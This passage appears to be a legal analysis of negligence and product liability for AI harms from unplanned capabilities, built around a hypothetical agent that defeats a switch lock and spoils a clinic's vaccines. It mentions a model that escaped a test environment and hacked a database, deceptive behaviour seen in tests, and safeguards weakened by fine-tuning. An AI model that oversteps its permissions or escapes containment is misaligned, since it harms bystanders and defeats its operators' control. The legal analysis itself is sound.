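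In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp into the tent and it fell down the manhole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was an unusual way for them to happen.

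A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. Someone had knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The court held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, although a splash would also have burned him. It is hard to see why an exploding lamp is an unusual way to get burned while an erupting vat is a different kind of accident.

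The third edition of the *Restatement of Torts* offers a more disciplined test, often called the risk standard. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child and she drops it on her toe, he is not liable for the broken toe, because what made his conduct careless was the risk that someone would be shot. A court applying this test must identify what the defendant did wrong before deciding how far liability extends.

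The clinic's loss fits many descriptions:

| Description of the harm | Was it foreseeable to the software firm? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent damages something | Yes, as it would be to almost anyone |
| An agent connected to switches cuts the power to equipment that needs it | Yes, if the firm knew that customers would connect the model to switches |
| A model trained on repair tickets uses a technician's trick to get past a lock | Yes, if a careful firm would have read the tickets |
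| An agent that is trying to save electricity spoils a clinic's vaccines overnight | Almost certainly not |

Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. The two middle descriptions seem the most useful, because each points to something the firm could have done. Under the broadest, the only precaution would be not using AI, and the narrowest would excuse nearly everyone.

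Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, favours describing the risk broadly. She thinks foreseeability is difficult mainly for alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Companies know about this problem and sell the technology anyway, so she considers it fair to ask only whether the general risk was foreseeable. Otherwise, she warns, companies could use the alignment problem to avoid liability. She thinks existing doctrine is flexible enough to allow this without reform. Taken literally, her approach would make almost any harm from a misaligned system foreseeable, so the foreseeability requirement would hardly limit liability. It would not amount to strict liability, because the claimant would still have to prove carelessness.

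### Calo's hybrid car

Calo, the law professor who spoke to Axios, imagined a harder case in a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM. A manufacturer sells a driverless hybrid car that experiments with its own systems to save fuel. About a month after the launch, one car learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine in the garage overnight. The exhaust fumes kill everyone in the house. The designers had considered collisions and empty fuel tanks, but not carbon monoxide.

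Calo thinks the family might well lose, because even strict liability usually requires a foreseeable category of harm. In 1954, for example, a court in Washington state refused to hold a company liable when vibrations from its blasting led mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. He expects that courts may have to rethink the role of foreseeability as more machines adapt in ways their makers did not plan, because otherwise there will be victims whom nobody has to compensate.

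The example is less baffling than Calo suggests. The family loses if the type of harm that had to be foreseeable is a road accident. But every car maker knows that exhaust fumes in an enclosed space can kill, and people have died after leaving cars with keyless ignition running in attached garages. The designers failed to foresee only that the car would start its own engine, which makes the case resemble the exploding lamp. The risk standard leads to the same result if the designers were careless in letting software experiment with an engine without restricting where the engine could run. A rule against running the engine in a closed garage would have saved the family, and the designers could have adopted it without predicting why the car might start its engine there.

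*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) objects that the scenario was unrealistic for the AI of the time. Selbst compares it with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of the program's moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. Avoiding defeat by phoning in a bomb threat would have been unpredictable in a very different sense. Selbst expected single-purpose systems to cause familiar types of harm, as when a diagnostic program misdiagnoses someone. He accepted that more general AI could cause unexpected types, but added that knowing a system could do anything might widen the range of harms that courts consider foreseeable.

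Selbst thought such general systems were many years away at best, but developers now sell general-purpose agents. Ramakrishnan mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database. This incident is much closer to the bomb threat than to a strange move in Go. After it, a developer releasing an agent today would struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined one getting past security barriers.

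### When does a warning make a surprise foreseeable?

Courts judge foresight by what people could have known at the time. In 1947, a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients at an English hospital because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, because no textbook warned of the danger until 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A hospital that stored its ampoules in the same way after 1951 could not have used this defence.

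AI developers often write the warnings themselves, in system cards, which report a model's abilities and test results. Ramakrishnan cites one from February 2025 in which OpenAI said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2026, the company reported that one of its models had reached that point. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability. Ramakrishnan also argues that fraud by AI agents is readily foreseeable, because researchers have already observed highly deceptive behaviour in tests.

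New laws add to this record. California and New York require large developers to publish plans for preventing certain catastrophic harms, including those caused when a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The plans address only catastrophes, but a developer with a written plan to stop its model from breaking into computers cannot easily claim it never considered that danger. Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners advises companies to document their risk controls. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, he predicts that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

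A warning should count for more if it suggests a precaution. Published research has found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a software firm that fine-tunes a model has reason to test its refusals again afterwards. A general statement that models sometimes behave unpredictably gives the firm almost no guidance. Courts could reasonably hold a firm responsible for ignoring the specific warning and give much less weight to the general one. The firm's size would probably not excuse it, because courts usually expect anyone who takes on specialised work to know what competent specialists know.

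Companies can also avoid learning about dangers. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) argues that ordinary people can't be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the companies that could predict it have the least incentive to try. Negligence law partly deals with this because courts consider what a company should have known, but a claimant then has to show what a diligent investigation would have found. Rane proposes a presumption against using AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A company could rebut it by publishing an analysis of its model's behaviour, or by having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its real uses.

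### What reasonable care requires

Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula for breach, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), omitting a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose the software firm's model runs in 500 buildings, in each building it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of cutting off something important, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected loss is $25,000 a year. A $2,000 test that would prevent half of these accidents is clearly worth doing.

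Nobody knows *P* for an unplanned capability. This is a reason to run cheap tests that give the firm a rough idea of it, rather than to assume that it is zero. Even a small risk can be enough for liability. The owners of two ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought their own case, with different evidence, and the Privy Council decided it in 1966. This time the judges accepted that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a slight risk of fire. They held the company liable because preventing the spill would have been easy and there was no good reason to let it continue.

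According to an article in Lawfare, courts would look at the care a company took in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining its system. Experiments on fine-tuning and tools suggest that a careful developer would test its model with the kinds of tools customers will connect, and would allow it many attempts. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it would also test how fine-tuning changes the model. A careful modifier would run the same tests before and after its own training. Calo recommends testing in virtual environments and in physical ones, such as the mock city that the University of Michigan built for driverless cars. He also wants companies to let outside researchers test their products without fear of a lawsuit.

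Staged release means starting with a few users or limited permissions and expanding if nothing goes wrong. The property company could have let the agent recommend changes for a month before giving it control of any switches. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has reason to test more thoroughly beforehand.

A company can monitor its product after release if it still has a connection to it. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such connection, so most of the monitoring is left to the deployer. Calo hopes machines will one day detect an unexpected opportunity and check with a person before acting on it.

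Selbst gives reasons to doubt human approval as a safeguard. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention and then taking over quickly. Doctors who receive too many automated warnings about drug interactions start to ignore them, and the system keeps a record that they did. A building manager who has to approve 200 switches a night will probably approve one they should have refused. Selbst borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Reasonable care would therefore mean asking for approval only when it matters, for example before the agent touches a circuit it does not recognise.

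A company cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors do no better. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), tugboats without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugboat owners supplied radios, but the court held that these owners should have, since an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could use the same reasoning to find AI developers at fault for not running a safety test that only one of their competitors runs.

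### Would more care have prevented the harm?

The clinic must also show that the carelessness made a difference. If the software firm skipped its tests, the clinic has to prove that proper tests would more likely than not have revealed the model's skill with locks. Suppose the model gets past a lock once in every 1,000 relevant tasks, and a reasonable test would have included 500 of them. The chance that the test would have revealed the behaviour is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so the clinic would lose on this point even though the firm was careless. With 1,000 tasks, the chance rises to 63% and the clinic would win on this point. In a real case, the experts would probably disagree about both how often the model gets past locks and how many tasks a reasonable test would include.

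The clinic could avoid this calculation by pointing to a precaution that works whether or not anyone knows about the skill. If the agent had needed permission to touch an unfamiliar circuit, the refrigerators would probably have stayed on. But the property company controlled the agent's permissions, so this argument is weaker against the developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that when an agent plans over many steps, the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Each can then say the other was better placed to prevent it.

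### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars think negligence is a poor fit for AI and would replace it with stricter or more specialised rules. Ramakrishnan disagrees, at least for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. He argues that these models need a general rule because the same model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field.

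Negligence applies even if nobody has sold anything. It can cover a company whose model escapes during internal use, one whose poor security lets thieves steal the weights, and one that carelessly gives a powerful but properly working model to a dangerous customer. It also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its maker and users, which, on one view, strict liability would tend to discourage. This flexibility is valuable for unplanned capabilities because nobody can list in advance how they will cause harm. But it also makes outcomes uncertain, since two juries could reach different conclusions about the same test programme.

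#### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has a serious gap, which he calls the remedial black hole. Negligence law generally protects people against bodily injury and property damage, but against financial loss or emotional distress alone only in narrow circumstances.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut. By the same reasoning, the clinic could claim for its vaccines. If the agent had cut the power for a day without spoiling anything, the clinic probably couldn't claim for cancelled appointments.

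Ramakrishnan gives more troubling examples, in which a sales agent defrauds a customer, a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress, and a security system locks an innocent shopper inside a store. Under existing US rules, the developer would generally owe these victims no duty of care, even if it was careless and the harm was foreseeable. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. People who hear the parrot talking about the markets and lose money by following its advice have no claim against the trader. The law treats the parrot and the fraudulent sales agent alike, although nearly everyone would see a difference between them.

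Ramakrishnan's solution is to give developers a new duty to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. An intentional tort is a deliberate civil wrong, such as deceit or false imprisonment. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless. He prefers this to a general duty to prevent emotional harm, which might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to.

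Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why courts could create such a duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, though he admits that victims could rarely show that they relied on the promise. Courts have also created new torts before, such as those protecting privacy. A stronger argument comes from *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to its agent's fraud, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

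The new duty would also cover some unauthorised access to computers, as in the alleged hacking of the Australian fitness class, where the person who lost a place suffered no physical damage. But it would not help anyone harmed by a capability that no careful developer could have foreseen. It would also leave courts to decide which wrongs to include. Ramakrishnan would include a model that publishes someone's private information, although he acknowledges this could be expensive for developers and would go well beyond present law.

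Another solution would make companies liable for an agent's wrongs as employers are for their employees'. Lior supports this and would place liability on whoever is best able to supervise and guide the agent. Ramakrishnan agrees that it would fill much of the gap, but he thinks it is harder to apply when the agent's behaviour was careless rather than intentional. A court can compare a diagnostic program with doctors, at least until most doctors rely on the same program, but it has no obvious standard for judging a general household assistant that accidentally burns down the house. He also wants to hold grossly careless data suppliers and testing companies liable, and it would be odd to treat them as the agent's employers.

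#### The proof-of-breach problem

A claimant may have a good case against a developer but be unable to afford to prove it. The developer has the records and most of the expertise. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading independent testing groups were founded by former employees of the big AI companies and depend on those companies for access to models, so claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. He expects that victims of outrageous behaviour will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries that the expense will lower their settlements or stop them from suing.

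Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioural malfunction" rule. If a model has behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer from that alone that its developer was careless. A court might treat behaviour as a malfunction if it would have been a crime or an intentional tort had a person done it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which courts have used since the 1860s, when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The jury could reject the inference, though Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

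The inference of carelessness makes sense for barrels because they rarely fall out of the windows of careful warehouses. For AI models, its strength depends on how much care reduces malfunctions. Suppose a fifth of developers are careless and their models malfunction five times per million tasks, while careful developers' models malfunction once. If all the models do the same amount of work, 56% of malfunctions come from careless developers, and the inference is reasonable. If the careful developers' models malfunction four times per million tasks, the figure is only 24%. Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind. The better argument for the rule is that it encourages the developer, which knows what it tested, to show its records.

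The rule would also be less useful to the clinic than to the victim of a chatbot that a single company built and ran. Getting past a lock to cut off a neighbour's power looks like a malfunction, but the jury would still have to decide whether it suggests carelessness by the developer, the software firm or the property company. The traditional version of *res ipsa loquitur* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of what caused the injury, and none of the three did. Ramakrishnan relies instead on a newer version, which applies if such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of a class of actors that includes the defendant.

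### Errors that care cannot prevent

Selbst's main criticism of negligence would still apply after both repairs. He writes about people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors, and he accepts that errors are often foreseeable in the ordinary legal sense. A doctor knows that a diagnostic program will sometimes be wrong. But if she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, and using the program is reasonable overall, she could not have avoided a resulting injury by taking more care. A court must then either hold her liable for every error, which is strict liability in practice, or leave the patient without compensation. Selbst expects courts to choose the second option, so a technology could reduce the total number of injuries but leave more of the injured without compensation.

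His argument is weaker for developers, who can change the model, limit what it can do and delay its release. A developer does not need to predict each error if it can make a group of errors less likely or less harmful. Yet some errors will remain after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and the people harmed by them will have no claim in negligence.

Selbst also doubts that courts will work out what reasonable care means for AI as they did for earlier technologies. Companies keep their methods secret, the right precautions vary from one use to another, and the technology changes quickly. Since he wrote, published test results and incident reports have somewhat reduced the secrecy problem. The speed of change is probably a bigger problem now, because a lawsuit can take years, and developers may have stopped using both the test and the model by the time a court decides whether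 the test was adequate.

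## Is a model with an unplanned capability a defective product?

In a product liability case, the clinic has to show that a company sold something unsafe, and even a careful company can lose. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees promise in this approach because courts can focus on the product rather than on developers' practices, which are often opaque. But the clinic must persuade a court both that a model is a product and that an ability nobody planned can be a defect. Even then, the company may be able to argue that nobody could have known about the ability.

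### Is a model a product in US law?

American courts have traditionally applied strict product liability to goods but not to services. According to Sharkey, courts were wary of holding doctors, architects and other professionals liable without fault. Many courts have also expected a product to be a physical object. Software fits neither idea well, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that US courts have typically treated it as a service.

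Sharkey thinks courts should drop these criteria and instead allow a claim if it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which would include AI because it operates at such a large scale. Such danger is a good reason to extend the law to AI, but it can't define a product, because a wobbly chair is a product even though it endangers only the person sitting on it.

The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with the chatbots in Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. She argued that the app's design was defective. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company replied that strict product liability did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025,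 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in the app's design and not in its ideas or expressions.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of the reasoning that courts had used for social media platforms. But the ruling was preliminary, so the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts need not follow it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court examined the question.

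The distinction between design and expression matters for unplanned capabilities because the same capability can cause harm through either. Suppose the model had explained to the building manager how to get past the lock, and he had done it himself. The developer could then have relied on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable to two people who needed liver transplants after trusting its mushroom guide. But the agent in the clinic's case turned off a circuit itself, and a court that followed *Garcia* could easily treat that as a matter of design.

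More rulings are likely. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to pause a separate case over two deaths while the state cases proceed. In another case, Google argues that product liability does not suit chatbots because their outputs change, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This seems weak as a general argument, because a car also behaves differently on ice and its brakes are still treated as part of a product.

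Juries may be moving faster than judges on this question. In March 2026, they returned verdicts against Meta and Google over harm to young users of their platforms, and both companies plan to appeal. In remarks to The New York Times that the ethics blogger Currier reposted, Sharkey said the digital era requires new definitions of a product, based on who has the information to prevent injuries.

### The EU's answer

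EU law will be much clearer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive or PLD, defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or reaches it through the cloud. The preamble names AI systems as an example and treats those who provide them as manufacturers. A product can be free of charge, as long as someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. (Free and open-source software from outside commercial activity is exempt.)

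Information, however, is not a product under the PLD. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached the same result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction but had no product liability claim. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expects AI companies to argue that a model's harmful output is also only information. He replies that *Krone* was a much simpler case, and that a model built into a product could count as a "related service", like the traffic data in a navigation system.

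A model's weights should not count as information just because they are a file of numbers, though a developer might argue that they do. The European Parliament and Council treat software as a product partly because it can cause damage when it runs, and weights likewise do nothing until a computer runs them. *Krone* will be more of an obstacle to a claim when a model gives somebody bad advice than when an agent operates a switch.

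### An ability from two harmless datasets

Suppose now that the software firm's repair tickets contained no tricks, and that the firm instead fine-tunes its model on two other datasets. The first is a collection of equipment manuals, one of which mentions that a certain remote switch accepts commands without a password for two minutes after it restarts, so that technicians can set it up. The second is a set of maintenance logs, from which the model learns to restart unresponsive equipment remotely. Nothing in either dataset is about getting past a lock. But a model that has learned from both can restart a locked switch and then operate it, and that is how the agent cuts off the clinic's refrigerators.

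This is a hypothetical, but a model that could identify Paris from scattered distances could plausibly make the connection. The clinic could try to prove any of the three kinds of defect that US law recognises.

#### Manufacturing defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent.

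The tuned model has no obvious equivalent of the fracture. Every copy has the same weights, and the software firm never had a blueprint for them. The clinic would have a better argument if the firm had decided to leave out the maintenance logs and a bug had let them in. The model would then differ from the one the firm specified, as a fractured bottle differs from its drawings. The same might be true if an attacker had secretly altered the data. But in the example, the firm trained the model on exactly the data it chose.

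#### A tax on safeguards?

Developers do specify what a finished model should not do, and this could turn many AI accidents into manufacturing defects. An ordinary machine's design specifies mechanisms, so an airbag that inflates exactly when its sensors reach the set values has followed its design, even if the passenger breaks a rib. The design of an AI safeguard often specifies an outcome instead, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every failure then departs from the design, so the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. Critics call this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safeguards.

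Suppose an unprotected agent would get past 1,000 locks a year and a safeguard stops 990 of these attempts. The company would pay for the other ten because its agent departed from its intended design, while a rival's agent with no safeguard would not have departed from its design. The rival might still be liable, because its victims could argue that leaving out an effective safeguard was a design defect. Treating departures from design as defects would therefore discourage safeguards most where that argument is weak, such as when the safeguard is experimental or the danger is hard to foresee. Society also most wants companies to try safeguards in those cases.

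Courts could avoid the problem by defining the intended design as the training the company specified and the failure rate it accepted. The critics prefer to ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers, since people who know that safeguards sometimes fail do not expect perfection. That test works for the property company, which could have read the warning before buying the model, but less well for the clinic, which had never heard of the model.

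#### Design defects

A design defect is present in every copy of a product made according to plan. The tuned model fits most naturally in this category, but American courts disagree about how to identify a design defect.

The older test is consumer expectations, which the second edition of the Restatement adopted in 1965. It treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In one of the California cases, *Raine*, the claimants argue that ChatGPT fails this test. A model with an unplanned capability is likely to fail it, because consumers rarely expect what even the maker did not know about. Nobody who buys an agent to save electricity expects it to restart a neighbour's switch and take control of it. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the test for cases in which people know from everyday experience how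 safe a product should be. The software firm would argue that nobody has everyday experience of fine-tuned models, and the clinic would answer that everybody understands the purpose of a lock.

According to Sharkey, most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for design, in which a jury weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. The third edition of the Restatement (1998) has a more demanding version that requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger while keeping the benefits. Sharkey notes that few courts strictly require such an alternative, but in practice a claimant who has a plausible one is much better off.

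Several alternatives were open to the software firm:

| Alternative design | What it would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the maintenance logs | Removes one half of the ability | The model gets worse at ordinary repairs |
| Train the model to refuse to get past locks | Makes the behaviour rarer | The model may refuse a technician who has permission |
| Block commands to any switch that is not on an approved list | Works whatever the model has learned | Somebody has to keep the list up to date |

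The choice among them could decide the case. Suppose again that the model runs in 500 buildings and the average loss is $50,000, but the ability has only a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing a loss in each building. The total expected loss is then $12,500 a year. If leaving out the logs would cost customers $40,000 a year in botched repairs, the firm was right to include them. If the approved list costs $3,000 a year and prevents nearly all the losses, the design without it is defective.

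The list has another advantage for the clinic, because somebody would have needed to know only that agents sometimes touch things they shouldn't. To leave out the logs as a precaution, they would have had to realise that the logs were dangerous in combination with the manuals. But the list belongs in the software around the model, and the software firm may say that installing it was the property company's job.

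Proving that a change in the data would have worked is also difficult. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for an expert witness to repeat it with the logs removed from the data and see whether the ability disappears. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same model could become misaligned in one training run and not in another on the same data, so the expert would have to train several models before drawing a conclusion. The experiment isn't feasible for the original model, whose training may have been very expensive.

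The third edition's test covers only foreseeable risks, so the software firm can again argue that nobody could have foreseen the combination. Some courts have instead assumed that the seller knew everything revealed at trial and asked whether a reasonable seller with that knowledge would have sold the product as it was. Oregon's supreme court did so in *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine* (1974), after a sanding machine threw a sheet of fibreboard at a worker. Under this approach, it does not matter that the ability was a surprise. No reasonable firm that knew its model could take over locked switches would have sold it without blocking it from doing so.

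#### Warnings

A product may also be defective because its maker did not adequately warn of a danger that was not obvious. American courts generally judge warnings by whether they were reasonable, so these claims resemble negligence claims. The software firm did not know that its model could take over a restarted switch, so it could not have warned customers about that. Even without foreseeing the takeover, it could have told them that the model had learned to restart equipment and that nobody had tested it on equipment with locks. A property company that read this warning might have limited the agent's access.

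The duty can continue after the sale. Sharkey points out that the third edition of the Restatement includes a duty to warn once the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that a product poses a substantial risk. If another customer had reported a strangely restarted switch in March, the firm would have had to warn customers before the clinic lost its vaccines in June.

The EU's Product Liability Directive states in its preamble that listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. In the EU, at least, a seller therefore can't protect itself with the standard notice that AI can make mistakes.

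#### The European test

The PLD uses a single test instead of these categories. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. The standard is what the general public may expect, so the clinic's unfamiliarity with AI does not matter. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a series with a known potential fault. The PLD's preamble repeats this idea, which fits software well because all copies of a model are alike.

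Two of the circumstances that courts must consider seem to apply directly to unplanned capabilities. One is the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with the product, which makes the switches relevant. The other is any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm.

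The firm could argue that this last passage, which looks decisive, covers only products that change after release. The model's weights were fixed when the firm sold it, so it already had the ability, though nobody had noticed. The clinic could reply that the passage rests on a legitimate expectation that designers prevent hazardous behaviour, which applies equally to a hidden ability. The clinic's reading seems better, and in any case the general test would probably be enough. Bertuzzi quotes the law professor Andrew Tettenborn asking what safety people should expect from a program that learns by itself, and they should surely expect at least that it won't take over a clinic's power supply.

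### Can the seller of a dataset be liable?

The clinic might also sue the publisher of the manuals or the company that sold the maintenance logs. In the United States, the clinic would first have to show that a dataset is a product. The court in *Winter* compared the mushroom guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, somewhat like a compass. A dataset for training models is arguably closer to a chart, since its buyer feeds it into a machine and may never read it. But the manuals were written as ordinary documents for people to read, and it would be strange if selling them to an AI company made the same words a product.

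The European Parliament and Council's rules allow a similar dispute. Under them, the content of digital files is not a product, but a "component" can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. A claimant could call the dataset a component of the model. The dataset's seller would answer that excluding information would mean little if training on it made it a component.

Neither argument helps much here, because the manual was accurate and the logs were a good record of competent maintenance. A component supplier is generally liable only if its own component was defective or, in US law, if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration caused the product's defect. In *Garcia*, the judge found that Google's alleged involvement supported the claim that it had substantially participated in this way, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI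 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A data company might have done so too if it advised the software firm to combine the logs with the manuals, and in what proportions, but not if it merely delivered a file.

The law therefore treats a data mixture much as it treats a recipe. Whoever chose and combined the ingredients is responsible for the result, even if each ingredient was safe. This seems right, since only that party is in a position to test the combination. A data seller would still be responsible for flaws in its own data, such as a large number of undisclosed tricks for defeating locks, although the claim might have to be for negligence.

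### Dangers that nobody could have known about

If the model is a defective product, the software firm's last resort is to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Courts have considered the same argument about asbestos, antibiotics and blood.

#### New Jersey's two answers

The Supreme Court of New Jersey gave two different answers within two years on whether manufacturers can defend themselves by saying that nobody knew of a danger. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them, and the court refused to allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be confusing and expensive.

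In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a woman's teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she was given as a small child. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. But it required the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger had not been reasonably available.

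Most American courts agree with *Feldman*. *Beshada* is stronger on incentives, because a company that must pay for harm from unknown dangers has a strong reason to look for them. *Feldman* is easier to defend as fair, since no one can warn of a danger that no one could have known about. Its rule that the defendant must prove the danger was unknowable is a sensible compromise for AI, because the software firm, unlike the clinic, knows what it tested and what it had read.

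#### The development-risk defence in Europe

Under the PLD, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant period includes the time the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control for as long as it can update the model, so it would probably have to show that the defect was undiscoverable throughout that time, not just on the day of release.

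The standard comes from *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). When the UK adopted the previous directive, it allowed a producer to escape liability if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the rule that way. It explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in the world, whatever the usual practice in the industry, provided that the knowledge was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: a study published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could hardly have found.

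By this standard, the software firm can't defend itself by saying that it is small or that its competitors do no better. A public preprint about models that combine facts from separate sources is far easier to find than the journal in Manchuria, even though nobody could read every preprint. Results that a rival laboratory keeps secret would not count. That exclusion matters a great deal in AI because companies may never publish much of the best evidence about their models.

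The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) would be even more dangerous for the firm. It concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to tell which bags did. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the defence does not cover a known danger, even if nobody can identify the items that carry it. Germany's highest civil court had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded. But in 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation.

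The comparison between a model with an unplanned capability and an infected bag of blood is convincing for well-documented problems, such as safeguards that weaken during fine-tuning, but much less so for an entirely new kind of ability. Infected blood differs from ordinary blood in a known way, and the doctors lacked only a means of detecting it. A firm whose model has an entirely new kind of ability did not know that this kind of fault existed. Its position is more like that of a drug company whose new drug has a side effect that no drug had caused before. Everybody in the industry knows that some models have dangerous abilities that their makers missed, even though nobody can reliably say which models, but everyone also knows that new drugs can have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, the defence would never apply to a drug.

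#### Countries that drop the defence

The answer also depends on the country. EU member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve a public interest. They must first notify the Commission and wait up to six months. A country could therefore abolish the defence for AI agents alone.

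Most countries seem to be keeping the development-risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that have kept it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, sometimes with exceptions for particular industries. Germany's bill made an exception for genetically engineered products, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland does not allow the defence, and its previous law didn't either. If the clinic's accident had injured somebody and the firm had met every condition of the defence, a German victim would have lost, but a Finnish victim could have won.

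### Was the ability ever undiscoverable?

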